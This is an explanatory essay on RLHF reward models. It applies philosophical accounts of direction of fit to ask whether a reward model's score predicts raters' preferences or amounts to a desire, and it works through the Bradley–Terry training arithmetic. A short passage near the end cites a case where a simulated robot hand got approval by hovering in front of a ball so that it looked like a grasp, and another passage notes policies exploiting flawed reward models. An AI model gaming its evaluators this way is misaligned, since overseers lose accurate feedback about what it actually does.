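# Do reward models want anything, or only predict what human raters prefer?

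## Reward models and the two directions of fit

A reward model is a neural network that predicts which of two responses from an AI system a person will prefer. It takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single score. Developers use the score to train a second network, the policy, which writes the responses. Training makes the policy more likely to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known through ChatGPT.

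The score is therefore both a forecast about people and the target for another system's training. Forecasts resemble beliefs and targets resemble desires, and philosophers have long had a way to tell beliefs from desires. Applying it to a reward model requires knowing how developers build and use one.

### From comparisons to a policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. Answer A warmly reassures the user that panic is a normal reaction, suggests one quick practice run and a couple of points to remember, and then gives the user permission to rest. Answer B bluntly tells the user that they'll be fine and should practise their slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. Both give much the same advice. No program can check which reply is better, so developers ask people.

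Those people are the raters, and the first step is to collect their choices. A rater sees the prompt with both answers and marks a preference, often on a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint for a tie, and then reduced each judgment to a choice of one answer before training. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the alternative. If both replies to the nervous speaker were terrible, a rater could still pick one, and a reward model could still learn from the pick. Suppose most raters pick A.

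Next, developers fit the reward model to the raters' choices. They usually start from a language model that already follows instructions and add a small output layer that produces one number, the score. Training uses a loss function that penalizes bad predictions, and it adjusts the network until the answers raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. The gap between two scores represents a probability, so a score for A far above B's is a prediction that a rater will very probably choose A. The finished reward model can also score answers no rater has seen, which developers need because training a policy takes far more judgments than people could supply at a reasonable cost.

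In the last step the policy receives prompts and writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The usual objective is to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a prompt, y is a response that the policy π has written, and r(x, y) is the score. E denotes the average over prompts and responses. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the model it started as, π_ref, and β sets the price of moving. Raters appear nowhere in this expression except through r. A policy that at first wrote replies like B half the time would, after enough of this training, write replies like A nearly always, and no rater need look at any of them.

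Lambert reports that InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model that set the standard recipe, used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 to train the policy. He numbers the steps differently, with instruction tuning as the first and both collecting preferences and fitting the reward model as the second, but the order is the same.

### Origins and present use

Researchers had already trained agents on human scores, but the modern pattern comes from a 2017 paper by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Raters compared one- to two-second video clips of agents playing Atari games or controlling simulated robots. The method suited tasks that people can recognize but not easily specify. For instance, about an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which nobody had a good formula.

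Their paper already describes the score in both ways. In explaining how they fit the learned reward function, they say it can be interpreted as a "preference-predictor" if a hidden reward is assumed to explain the rater's judgments. In their account of how the agent learns, the same function supplies the quantity the agent maximizes. The two descriptions are consistent, since the paper is about getting agents to work and each description is accurate for the stage it covers.

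A year later Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, turned the technique into a research programme for making agents behave as their users intend. They separated learning what to achieve, which is the reward model's role, from learning how to achieve it. On their account, someone who understands the reward function knows what the agent is optimizing for, and so can tell whether the agent's intentions match the user's. This moves the emphasis from prediction to purpose, but they ascribe the purpose to the agent and do not suggest that the reward model has any intentions of its own.

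Learned reward models now supply a smaller share of the reward used in training than they did when ChatGPT appeared. When a program can check an answer, developers tend to base the reward on that check, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) calls these verifiable rewards the method of choice for training models to reason. The same paper describes their extension to rubrics, which cover preferences and answer style as well as correctness. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), learned reward models are left with questions that no program can settle, such as whether a response is helpful. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes two models from the same family, the larger of which, Super, went through reinforcement learning on both verifiable rewards and human feedback, while the smaller Lightning had only verifiable rewards.

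A developer can use a reward model without training one. *Rufus-Air* (2026) used an existing open model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, to make final responses concise, helpful and harmless. It left instruction-following prompts out of this stage because the reward model could not reliably judge whether a response met a complicated set of constraints. Other recipes have the reward model generate more text before it gives a score. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the reward model reasons through the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, then scores and ranks them.

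Developers can also train on raters' choices without a reward model. Direct preference optimization, which *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes as a standard alternative for open-weight models, trains the policy directly on the pairs of responses that raters compared. So although Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data used during reinforcement learning, that alone does not establish that a separate network turned the data into scores. The question of belief and desire here concerns only systems that use such a network.

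### The shopper and the detective

The distinction between the two directions of fit, which bears on the reward model's score, goes back to the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. In *Intention* (1957), she imagines a man who goes round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If all goes well, the two lists end up the same.

A shopper's list and a detective's record of what the shopper buys differ in what counts as a mistake. If the shopper has butter on his list and comes home with margarine, he can't fix the mistake by changing the word on his list, because the error is in what he did. If the detective wrote "butter" when the shopper bought margarine, the error is in the notebook, and he should correct it there. Michael Thompson, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998),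 writes that when there is a mismatch, the detective alters his list and the shopper alters the contents of his basket.

Philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit. The direction of fit of a list or a state of mind depends on whether it or the world should change when the two disagree. The wording of the two lists doesn't show which is the record and which is the instruction, because that depends on how their owners used them. The shopper's list expresses an intention if he wrote it himself and works as an order if his wife wrote it for him, but either way the basket has to match the list.

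In the philosophy of mind, belief and desire are the standard examples of the two directions of fit. A belief has mind-to-world fit. If I believe that there is butter in the fridge and there is none, my belief is false and I ought to give it up. A desire has world-to-mind fit. If I want there to be butter in the fridge and there is none, I have made no error and need not give up the desire, and it may be sensible to buy some. Anscombe wrote about intention and action, and later writers extended the distinction to desires in general. Applying it to a number that a neural network produces extends it further, and using the phrase "mind-to-world" for that number does not assume that a reward model has a mind.

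### What a high score could mean

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2.1 and answer B a score of 0.4. The higher score can be read as an entry in the detective's notebook, recording that raters prefer A. If a new group of raters looked at the pair and mostly chose B, the score would be wrong, and developers who wanted a better reward model would retrain it. The score can also be read as an item on the shopper's list, specifying that the policy should produce A. If the policy then writes B, the training algorithm changes the policy and leaves the score as it is.

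Both kinds of correction occur in RLHF, and they can involve the same reward model. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which trains AI agents to handle personal information properly, separates them into two phases. In Phase A the reward model learns to match the average vote of human annotators, who indicate on a scale from −2 to +2 which of two responses they prefer and how strongly. Any disagreement with that average counts against the reward model's output. In Phase B the trained reward model provides the reward by giving a single score to each pair of the agent's own responses, and a low score counts against the agent's output.

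In a variation on Anscombe's story, someone gives the detective's notebook, which records what one man bought, to a second man as his shopping list, unchanged. Suppose the detective mistakenly wrote "butter" when the first man bought margarine. The notebook is then wrong as a record, but if the second man brings home margarine, he has still failed to follow his list, even though the first man bought margarine. Similarly, when a reward model wrongly predicts what raters prefer, a policy can score well by writing a response that the raters don't actually prefer.

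One flaw in the comparison with the lists is that both lists are about groceries, while the two readings of the score have different subjects. "Raters prefer A" is about people, and "let there be A" is about a piece of text. A desire with the same content as the prediction would be a desire *that raters prefer A*, which could in principle be satisfied by changing the raters' tastes without writing A at all. Calling the score a desire therefore doesn't specify what the desire would be for.

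This raises two questions, and answering one does not settle the other. The first is which direction of fit the score has, given the role it plays. It might have mind-to-world fit, like a belief about raters, or world-to-mind fit, like a desire for certain outputs. It might also have both, or have one while developers train the reward model and the other while they train the policy.

The second question is whether optimizing against a predictor, which means changing another system so that the predictor gives its outputs higher scores, could turn the predictor into something that wants. This is a separate question because something can direct behavior without wanting anything. A shopping list directs the shopper, but any desire for butter belongs to the shopper or his wife. Similarly, a score could direct a policy's training while the desires belong only to the developers, the raters, or the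 trained policy, where Leike and colleagues place the objective.

The second question is awkward because the optimization happens outside the reward model. The reward model in *Rufus-Air* came ready-made from other developers, and the training that followed changed only the policy. If the reward model wanted nothing before that training and wanted something afterwards, it acquired a desire without any change to its weights. In the original design of Christiano and colleagues, by contrast, raters kept comparing new clips of the agent's behaviour and the reward model kept learning from those comparisons, so changes in the policy could lead to changes in the reward model. How much this difference matters depends on whether a desire is a fact about the inside of a system or about what other systems do with its states.

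## How the score is corrected when raters disagree with it

A belief shows its direction of fit when it turns out to be wrong. For a reward model, the equivalent moment comes in training, when the score favours one response and the rater picks the other. What happens next follows from a short formula called the Bradley–Terry model. Statisticians devised it in the 1950s for ranking things from paired comparisons, and it remains the usual choice for reward models that learn from pairs:

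P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, a rater is equally likely to choose either response. If A scores one point higher than B, the probability that the rater will choose A is 73%, and if A scores three points higher, it is 95%.

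The usual loss function is the log loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the response the rater chose:

loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss is 0.11 if the model gave the chosen response a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the probability was 0.1. The loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

### One disagreement, worked through

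Suppose that early in training the reward model scores A, the warm reply to the nervous speaker, at 1.2 and B, the blunt one, at 0.4. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can treat the two scores as numbers that training changes directly. In a real network, training changes weights that the scores of all responses depend on.

A's score is 0.8 higher than B's, so the predicted probability that the rater prefers A is σ(0.8), or 0.69. The rater picks B, which had a predicted probability of 0.31, so the loss is −ln 0.31, or 1.17.

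The training algorithm then calculates how the loss would change if each score moved slightly. The slope is 0.69 for A's score and −0.69 for B's, which means that raising A's score would increase the loss and raising B's would reduce it. The algorithm moves each score against its slope, and developers control how far by setting a step size. With a step size of 0.5, the new scores are

r_A = 1.2 − 0.5 × 0.69 = 0.855

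r_B = 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.69 = 0.745

A's lead shrinks to 0.11, and the predicted probability of A falls from 0.69 to 0.53. If the rater had picked A, the same rule would have moved the scores less, to 1.355 and 0.245, because the prediction would have been closer to the outcome.

When a rater disagrees with the reward model's score, training adjusts the score. The rater's choice enters the calculation as a fixed label, so the algorithm cannot reduce the loss by changing that label.

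Over many votes, the difference between two responses' scores settles at a value that matches how raters divide. Suppose 60% of raters would choose A and 40% would choose B. Each vote for A widens A's lead and each vote for B narrows it, by an amount that depends on how far off the prediction was. The two effects balance when the predicted probability of A is 0.60, which corresponds to a lead of about 0.41.

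### What makes a score wrong

Judging a reward model takes many comparisons. One vote for B does not show that a prediction of 0.69 for A was wrong, just as one dry day does not show that a 69% chance of rain was a bad forecast. The comparisons also have to be new, because a large network can memorize the choices in its training data without learning anything that applies to other responses. Developers therefore test the model on comparisons they kept out of training. Held-out accuracy is the share of these comparisons in which the model gives the higher score to the response the rater chose.

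If 70% of raters preferred A in every pair, even a reward model that predicted this exactly would reach only 70% accuracy on individual choices. Accuracy gives equal credit to predictions of 0.51 and 0.99 when the rater picks A, so developers who care about the probabilities can also calculate the log loss on the held-out pairs. Both measures compare the scores with what people chose. Developers treat those choices as the standard, so when the results are poor, they conclude that they need a better reward model or better data.

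When a reward model's score disagrees with a rater's label, sometimes the label is wrong. A rater may click the wrong button, and developers who discover this can discard the label. They discard it because it misreports what the rater preferred, so the rater's preference is still the standard. If developers discarded labels merely because the reward model disagreed with them, they would be altering the evidence to fit the model's predictions.

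### Where the mistake lies

In Anscombe's example, a shopper buys what is on his list while a detective lists what he buys. If the purchases don't match the shopper's list, the mistake is in the purchases, but if they don't match the detective's list, the mistake is in the list. A reward model's score is like the detective's list during training, because when it disagrees with the raters, the mistake is in the score.

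Later philosophers turned her question into claims about what ought to change. Frost (2012) discusses two such claims in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*. John Searle says a belief is responsible for matching the world, and Mark Platts writes that the world should, "crudely", change to fit our desires. Frost calls these "no theory" theories because neither explains what sort of responsibility or "should" is involved. This omission is most awkward for desire because, as Frost observes, there is no moral sense in which the world should change to satisfy somebody's desire to commit murder out of curiosity.

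At least in training, it is easier to explain why the score should match raters' choices. Developers build a reward model to predict those choices, so one that predicts them badly fails at its purpose. People hold thermometers to a similar standard without crediting them with beliefs, so passing Anscombe's test shows only that the score has a belief's direction of fit.

Frost thinks philosophers should give up the idea of direction of fit. The image of two arrows between mind and world suggests that belief and desire stand in the same relation to the world, only reversed, but Frost thinks no single relation has these two versions. Frost also denies that Anscombe had any such relation in mind, and reads her as contrasting mistakes in judgment, a state of mind that can be false, with mistakes in performance, an event that can fail.

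The Bradley–Terry loss fits easily into Frost's version, because it penalizes something much like mistakes in judgment. That version also affects what can count as evidence of desire. When a policy writes a low-scoring response and the training algorithm changes the policy, the failure is in the policy's performance. On Frost's reading, that failure does not show what kind of state the score is, because Anscombe's account of the shopper is about what he did in the shop.

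### Smith's test: does it lapse or persist?

Michael Smith tried to define direction of fit without appealing to mistakes. His test, in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987) and later in his book *The Moral Problem* (1994), is how a state responds to a conflicting perception. Roughly, a belief that p tends to disappear when the person has a perception with the content that not-p, while a desire that p tends to survive that perception and disposes the person to bring p about.

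Let p be "raters prefer A to B". In the worked example, a vote for B counted as evidence against p and removed most of A's lead. A few more such votes would reverse the order. The reward model did nothing to make the next rater choose A. In both respects, the score behaves as Smith says a belief does.

Developers choose the step size, which controls how far each vote moves a score. With a step size of 0.05, the same vote for B would lower the prediction for A from 0.69 to only about 0.675. With a step size of 2, the prediction would fall to 0.12. A small enough step might seem to make the score something like a desire, because the score would hardly respond to contrary evidence.

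A forum post titled *direction of fit* describes a robot that shakes hands. The robot starts with an expectation of how a handshake will go, and a single parameter sets how far it revises that expectation during the handshake. At a low setting the robot keeps its expectation and grips forcefully, while at a high setting it adapts completely and grips weakly. The post concludes that the parameter determines the direction of fit. But the robot has an arm, so an expectation it does not revise becomes a force on the other person's hand. A reward model with a tiny step size changes its scores slowly but exerts no force on raters.

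Frost's criticism of Smith explains why the two cases differ. On Smith's definition, a belief is disposed only to lapse in the face of contrary evidence, while a desire is disposed to persist in the face of it and to move the person to act. Smith does not show that these three dispositions can occur only in these combinations, and Frost mentions that philosophers use the name "besire" for a state that would lapse like a belief but still move people to act. A score that changes very slowly has another combination that Smith leaves out, because it persists but has no disposition to act.

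### Objections to the test, and how far they carry over

In *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, Sobel and Copp (2001) argue that Smith's test misclassifies some of people's beliefs and desires. Their examples include beliefs that survive contrary evidence and desires that give way easily. Fred sees enormous black clouds and agrees that it looks like rain, but remains sure that it will not rain. Jim won't let any appearance shake his belief that 2 + 2 = 4. Sue supports the San Francisco 49ers until they start losing, and then wants a different team to win. By Smith's test, Fred and Jim would not believe what they say they believe, and Sue would never have wanted the 49ers to win.

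Smith also suggests that, in hard cases, people may show a desire by being willing to enter a lottery with the desired outcome as the prize. Sobel and Copp reply that Sue wanted the 49ers to beat their opponents in a contest, which a lottery can't make happen.

Their deeper objection is that a perception does not dislodge a belief unless the person accepts it as evidence. An experienced driver who sees what looks like a puddle on a hot, dry road still believes that the road is dry, because she knows that the puddle is an illusion. But accepting something as evidence already involves having a belief about it, so the test is circular: it defines belief by its reaction to another belief. Leaving the new state unspecified does not help, because new states can also drive out intentions and desires. A new desire not to visit Paris can drive out an intention to visit it, and contentment with never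 having seen Paris can drive out the desire to see it.

The circularity is less of a problem for a reward model. The item that conflicts with the score is a recorded choice, and developers can say what it is and how it enters the loss without using the word "belief". The standard loss also has no equivalent of the driver's experience, since it doesn't discount any label as unreliable. So for a reward model, Smith's test can identify the incoming evidence without assuming what it is meant to explain, which Sobel and Copp say it cannot do for people.

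A drawback of this solution is that the reward model never receives the label, whereas Smith has both the perception and the belief it threatens. Only the training algorithm uses the label, and it then changes the network. The network alone therefore does not take account of the evidence.

### Background intentions and reasons

Lloyd Humberstone's "Direction of Fit" (1992) looks behind a belief or a desire to a further intention that the person has concerning it. Frost gives the account in two formulas:

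Belief: Intend(¬Bp / ¬p)

Desire: Intend(p / Wp)

B stands for believing, W for wanting, and the stroke for "given that". Someone who believes there is butter in the fridge intends not to believe it given that there is none, while someone who wants butter in the fridge intends that there be some, given that she wants it.

Frost raises two objections to Humberstone's account. The first is that people can feel alienated from their desires. Someone trying to give up smoking may crave a cigarette without intending to have one. Humberstone concedes that "intend" is therefore not quite the right word, but he doesn't supply a better one. The second is that the account is circular. It uses intentions to explain both directions of fit, but an intention already has one of those directions, since it is a state that the world is supposed to match.

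A reward model has no intentions about its own scores, so on Humberstone's account as it stands, the score has neither direction of fit. But its developers intend that the score should not favour A if raters do not favour A, which has the same form as the intention behind a belief. Frost's charge of circularity matters much less here than it would in a general explanation of belief and desire, because developers' intentions can help to classify something they made even if nobody has a theory of intention. Applied this way, the account gives the score a direction of fit derived only from people's intentions, like that of the two lists in Anscombe's story.

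Alex Gregory proposes using reasons instead. In *Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012), he argues that a problem similar to the standard objection to Smith also affects Humberstone, and that the difference between belief and desire is normative. Paar (2025), in *Normative Direction of Fit in Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, quotes Gregory's definition of desire, on which a state is a desire that P if, when P is not the case, the state gives the person a subjective reason to make P the case. A subjective reason is, roughly, a reason a person has given how things seem to her.

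Gregory's definition handles Sue's case. While she supports the 49ers, she has a reason to help them win if she can, even though she will stop supporting them after two defeats. The definition also gives a clear result for the score in training. If the score is higher for A but raters prefer B, the mismatch gives the developers a reason to correct the score and gives nobody a reason to make raters prefer A.

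Sobel and Copp object to normative accounts in general. They agree that different norms apply to belief and desire, but think this is because the two already differ in some other way. On their view, if beliefs ought to track the world and desires need not, that must be because beliefs can track it. Their demand for an underlying difference is reasonable, and it is easy to meet in a reward model. Training makes the scores vary with raters' choices, and developers can measure how closely they do so without appealing to norms. This doesn't establish whether to correct the score or the choice when they disagree, since a shopper's purchases also vary with his shopping list. But during training the loss function determines which to correct, because only the score can be changed to reduce the loss.

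None of this proves that a predictive state can't also be a desire. *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?* examines the view that desires are a kind of belief, and argues that this view is consistent with a difference in direction of fit. On that view, a belief-like state could be a desire if it was about reasons for action. But the Bradley–Terry loss trains a network to predict which response a rater will choose, so its predictions are about raters' choices rather than reasons for action.

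### Votes that leave the ranking unchanged

Correction is harder than the worked example suggests. A reward model can train on a rater's choice and still score the rejected response higher, which might look like the persistence that Smith associates with desire.

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) measured how often an open-source reward model from the OpenAssistant project gave the higher score to the response that a human had rejected. It counted such pairs of responses as misaligned. The study used two versions of the model to score 160,800 pairs from a public Anthropic dataset of human choices about helpfulness and harmlessness. The earlier version had learned from three datasets for tasks such as summarizing text, and the later version had also learned from the Anthropic dataset.

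Training on the dataset raised agreement with the human choices from 57% to 74% of pairs. The later version still scored the rejected response higher in the other 26%, a share that Revel and colleagues call "alignment resistance". In their abstract, they apply the 26% to portions of the data where a language model disagreed with the human choices, but by their definition and results it is a share of all the pairs.

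They also used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, to label each response as helpful or harmless, and worked out from these labels which response it favoured.

| Ranking before training on the pairs | Ranking afterwards | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the human choice | With it | 26% | 74% |
| With it | With it | 48% | 86% |
| Against it | Against it | 18% | 34% |
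| With it | Against it | 8% | 47% |

All the pairs share the same weights, so a network that adjusts to every vote can still produce both of these results. The 18% in the third row seem resistant to correction, and, more surprisingly, training on the human choices made the ranking of the 8% in the fourth row worse.

In a toy case, a reward model can measure only how warm a response is, so the scores of a warm response and a blunt one differ by a single weight, w. Raters compare ten such pairs, choosing the warm response in nine and the blunt one in the tenth. Each of the nine votes pushes w up by an amount proportional to 1 − σ(w), and the tenth pushes it down by an amount proportional to σ(w). The pushes cancel when σ(w) = 0.9, since nine pushes of 0.1 balance one push of 0.9. At that point the model still ranks the tenth pair wrongly, with a loss of 2.30 on that pair, and further training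 on the same data will not correct it.

The tenth vote had its full effect, but the other nine outweighed it. Fred's confidence that it will not rain would look much less stubborn if he had nine good forecasts. A model that started with w at −1 would have ranked the tenth pair correctly at first, then lost that ranking as it learned from the other pairs, as happened with the 8%.

Some of the 26% may also not be mistakes about what raters prefer. The dataset records a choice for each pair, and a different rater might have chosen differently. If 74% of raters on average preferred the more popular response, even a perfect predictor of the split would disagree with about 26% of individual choices. The Revel study doesn't show how close the real raters were to that figure, but many of the pairs seem to have been hard to separate. Revel and colleagues often found the pairs they read indistinguishable.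 GPT-4 Turbo rated neither response better in 73% of pairs, so the agreement rates in the table presumably cover only the rest. The low rates in the last two rows also suggest that many pairs were hard to separate, because GPT-4 Turbo tended to disagree with the human on the same pairs as the reward model did.

The reward model was trained on these pairs, so the 74% is not a held-out accuracy. A larger network could have memorized every choice and reduced the resistance to zero, but it might then have predicted new raters' choices less accurately. When a pair is nearly a toss-up, a good predictor should not change everything it has learned to agree with one person.

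Some of the 26% may still be real error. Revel and colleagues had another language model, Mistral 7B, rewrite a random 1% of the pairs in a different style while keeping the meaning, and the reward model's agreement with the original human choices fell from 74% to 71%. Only changes in how positive the responses sounded had a statistically significant effect. When the chosen response became less positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to the wrong ranking were 1.13 times as high. This suggests that the scores depend partly on tone, although the comparison assumes that people would have made the same choices after the rewriting, and a rater who liked a response for its cheerfulness might not have.

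Whichever explanation is right for a given pair, the score's persistence meets only half of what Smith requires of a desire. The other half is missing because the reward model did not dispose anyone to make the choices that would have matched its scores. Even the faulty rankings in the study are errors in predicting people, and Revel and colleagues identify them by comparing the scores with what people chose.

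### When the reward model is frozen

Developers often stop training the reward model before they begin training the policy. *Rufus-Air* used a ready-made reward model that was frozen in this way. A frozen model's scores for A and B stay the same however many raters choose B, so it no longer has the disposition that Smith's test relied on, which was to drop a score when raters contradict it.

By Smith's test alone, the frozen score is no longer like a belief, because it doesn't change when raters disagree with it. It isn't like a desire either, because it hasn't acquired a disposition to bring about the preferences it predicts. One could answer that its disposition to change is only suspended, since developers can resume training. A sleeping person still has beliefs that don't respond to what is happening in the room. But that answer doesn't cover a model that nobody will ever retrain because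 the developers lost the training code and the company closed. Even then, if raters prefer B, a score that predicts otherwise is wrong.

This is easier to explain if a state can be correct or incorrect without being open to revision. In *Reconceiving Direction of Fit*, Archer argues that philosophers have conflated the two. Someone who assumes something for the sake of argument, or fantasizes about it, represents things as being a certain way, as a believer does, but need not give up the assumption or fantasy when it proves false. Archer concludes that whether a state must be revised when it is false depends on its aim, since belief aims at truth and assumption does not, and that its direction of fit depends on which inferences it can support.

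In one of Archer's examples, "The office door is shut" and "If the office door is shut, then Professor Smith is away" together imply that Professor Smith is away. The command "Shut the office door!" and the same conditional imply nothing about Professor Smith. Beliefs, assumptions and fantasies can serve as premises, as the statement does, but desires, like the command, cannot. For example, a man at a fan convention who is pretending to be Harry Potter can validly infer that Voldemort killed his parents, although he believes neither the premise nor the conclusion.

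A score from a frozen reward model can support inferences as a statement can. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 0.8 for A implies that about 69 of every 100 raters would choose A. If only 40 do, the prediction was wrong. The score can also help someone decide what to do: "Produce whichever response has the higher score; A has the higher score; so produce A." The first sentence gives the instruction, and the score supplies the factual premise. The objective used to train a policy contains a similar instruction.

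Archer's account only partly applies to a reward model, because it concerns inferences that a thinker makes, and in these examples a person draws the conclusion. It also requires that the score's content can be true or false, which depends on what the score is about. But it does show that a frozen score can keep a belief's direction of fit when it can no longer be revised as a belief can. The human state closest to such a score is then an assumption, which someone holds fixed while working out what follows from it.

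Anscombe's test leads to the same conclusion. Mistakes in the detective's notebook are still mistakes even if he never opens it again. A frozen reward model can even become wrong without changing. Suppose its training data came from raters who liked long answers, and a few years later most raters like short ones. The scores are then out of date, as a record can be. A person who still liked long answers would not be out of date in that sense, even if everyone else had come to prefer short ones.

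However, the developers might like what the old model rewards and decide to keep it whatever the new raters prefer. They would then no longer have the intention that gave the score its borrowed fit on the adapted version of Humberstone's account, and they would have stopped holding the score to the standard of prediction. The standard changes because of their decision about what the scores are for, which they could also have made about a reward model that was still being updated. Fixing the weights does not change the standard by itself.

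### Who does the correcting?

The other difficulty is that a reward model never corrects itself, even in training. A separate algorithm changes its weights, much as a detective crosses out errors in a notebook.

The algorithm would also run exactly as before if a programmer accidentally swapped "chosen" and "rejected" throughout the dataset. The finished model would then give its highest scores to the responses that raters liked least. The developers would consider these scores wrong, but nothing in the network or the algorithm would indicate a fault, because the loss would be just as low as if the labels were right. This is good evidence that the standard of predicting what raters *prefer* comes from the people who chose the data and the purpose.

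Someone who thinks the reward model has beliefs of its own could answer that people don't supervise their own corrections either. A person who believes it is dry outside and then sees rain through the window drops that belief without deciding to. Frost describes David Velleman's view that mental mechanisms that track the truth regulate our beliefs, and people don't design or run their own mechanisms. If an automatic process can revise a person's belief, it seems arbitrary to discount the training algorithm just because it is automatic.

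A person's perception and memory are parts of her, and they keep revising her beliefs as she meets new evidence. A reward model is corrected by a training algorithm outside the network, which works only while developers run it and which they can also run on other networks. One can also count the network, the algorithm and the supply of new comparisons as a single system. In the original design of Christiano and colleagues, raters kept comparing new clips while the agent learned, so this larger system did keep correcting its predictions. The case for a belief-like disposition is stronger for that system than for a network that somebody has downloaded and frozen.

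Sobel and Copp think the most promising account distinguishes beliefs from desires by several roles, including the inferences they take part in and how they change a person's overall state of mind. On that account, even the larger system would fall well short of an ordinary believer. In the systems described so far, the score takes part in few such inferences or changes unless a person or another program uses it. So the score can have mind-to-world fit, in the limited sense that a mismatch with raters counts against it, without being a belief that the reward model holds.

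Where we draw the reward model's boundary also affects the case for calling its score a desire. In RLHF, an outside algorithm changes the reward model to agree with raters, and an outside algorithm later changes the policy to produce higher-scoring responses. If we deny that the first change gives the reward model anything like a belief because the algorithm is outside it, we can't cite the second as proof that the reward model wants high-scoring responses. If outside changes do count, the reward model's training already gives the score a belief's direction of fit, since the score is changed to match what raters prefer.

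## What the score represents: raters' preferences, quality, or only a ranking

Training adjusts a reward model's scores when they conflict with raters' choices, but this doesn't settle what the scores mean. In the earlier example, A, the warm reply to the nervous speaker, scored 2.1, and B, the blunt one, scored 0.4. A's lead of 1.7 might mean that these raters would probably choose A, or that A is the better answer. Or it might only rank A above B, in which case the size of the lead has no meaning.

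These readings lead to different assessments of a score when a reply contains a mistake that raters don't notice. Suppose reply B correctly tells the speaker that the conference opens at nine, reply A says ten, and most raters still choose A for its tone. A higher score for A is then right if the score predicts raters' preferences, wrong if it measures quality, and neither if it only ranks the replies.

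### Predicting a friend's taste

A person can know what a friend likes without liking it herself. Nadia hates coriander, but when she buys lunch for Tom, who loves it, she ranks coriander soup above mushroom soup. That ranking represents Tom's preference. She prefers mushroom soup and chooses it when she buys soup for herself.

If Tom stopped liking coriander, Nadia would have a reason to change the ranking she keeps for him, but not to change what she eats. Someone who found the two-line ranking on a napkin couldn't tell whether it recorded Tom's taste, Nadia's own or a food critic's verdict.

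Predicting Tom's orders correctly doesn't show how Nadia does it either. If she loved coriander too, she could ask herself which soup she would rather have, and she would be right as long as their tastes agreed. She could also have learned the rule "coriander beats mushroom" and forgotten that it was about Tom. Similarly, a reward model with high held-out accuracy might represent raters, or it might apply a standard that happens to agree with theirs.

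### Scores without a zero

The Bradley–Terry loss uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. If we add a constant c(x) to every score for prompt x, the difference stays the same:

(r(x, A) + c(x)) − (r(x, B) + c(x)) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

Scores of 102.1 and 100.4 therefore give the same prediction as 2.1 and 0.4, that 85% of raters will choose A. The constant can differ between prompts, so the loss doesn't determine whether A, at 2.1, is better or worse than a reply to a different prompt that scores 3.0.

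The constant makes no difference to the policy either. If training maximizes the usual objective exactly, the policy ends up as

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all responses add up to 1. Adding c(x) to the scores multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same amount, exp(c(x)/β), which cancels. So nothing in the training gives a high score the meaning "this answer is good" in an absolute sense. At most, it could mean that one answer is better than another.

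The scores represent more than a ranking, because the size of the lead matters too. Doubling every score keeps all the rankings but makes the predictions wrong. A lead of 0.41, which correctly predicts a 60–40 split, becomes 0.82 and predicts 69–31. Doubling the scores also affects the policy as halving β would, moving it further from its starting point. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, writes that training with any reward model that has the same preference rankings will have the same outcome. That is true of a system that picks the highest-scoring of several responses, but not of the objective above.

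The lead measures how reliably raters choose A, which can differ from how much better A is. If two replies differ only by a spelling mistake, nearly every rater may choose the clean one, and the lead will be large although the difference is trivial. If one reply would transform the speaker's career but raters split evenly over whether for better or worse, the lead will be close to zero. The score's scale therefore fits a prediction of these raters' choices better than a measure of quality.

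### What raters believed when they chose

Even a perfect prediction of raters' choices may misdescribe what they want, because people choose partly based on what they believe. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which an AI system had to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. The evaluators watched on video and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp. A high score for this behaviour would have correctly predicted their approval, but they wanted the hand to hold the ball.

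Lang and Forré propose to model such beliefs explicitly. They describe each stretch of behaviour by its features. They assume that a person attaches a value to each feature, and that her feedback is the sum of these values, each weighted by how strong she *believes* the feature is. In the robot example, the evaluator believes that the feature "grasped" has a strength of 1, but its true strength is 0. A developer who knew this could attribute her approval to grasping rather than to hovering in front of the ball.

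Knowing what the evaluator believes may still not be enough to work out what she values. Suppose she thinks she sees both a grasp and a smooth arm movement in every clip, and she gives each clip 4 points. Her feedback would be the same whether grasping is worth 4 and smoothness 0, or grasping is worth 1 and smoothness 3. The difference matters once the robot can do one without the other. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the combinations of features she believes she has seen span, in the linear algebra sense, all the combinations that can really occur.

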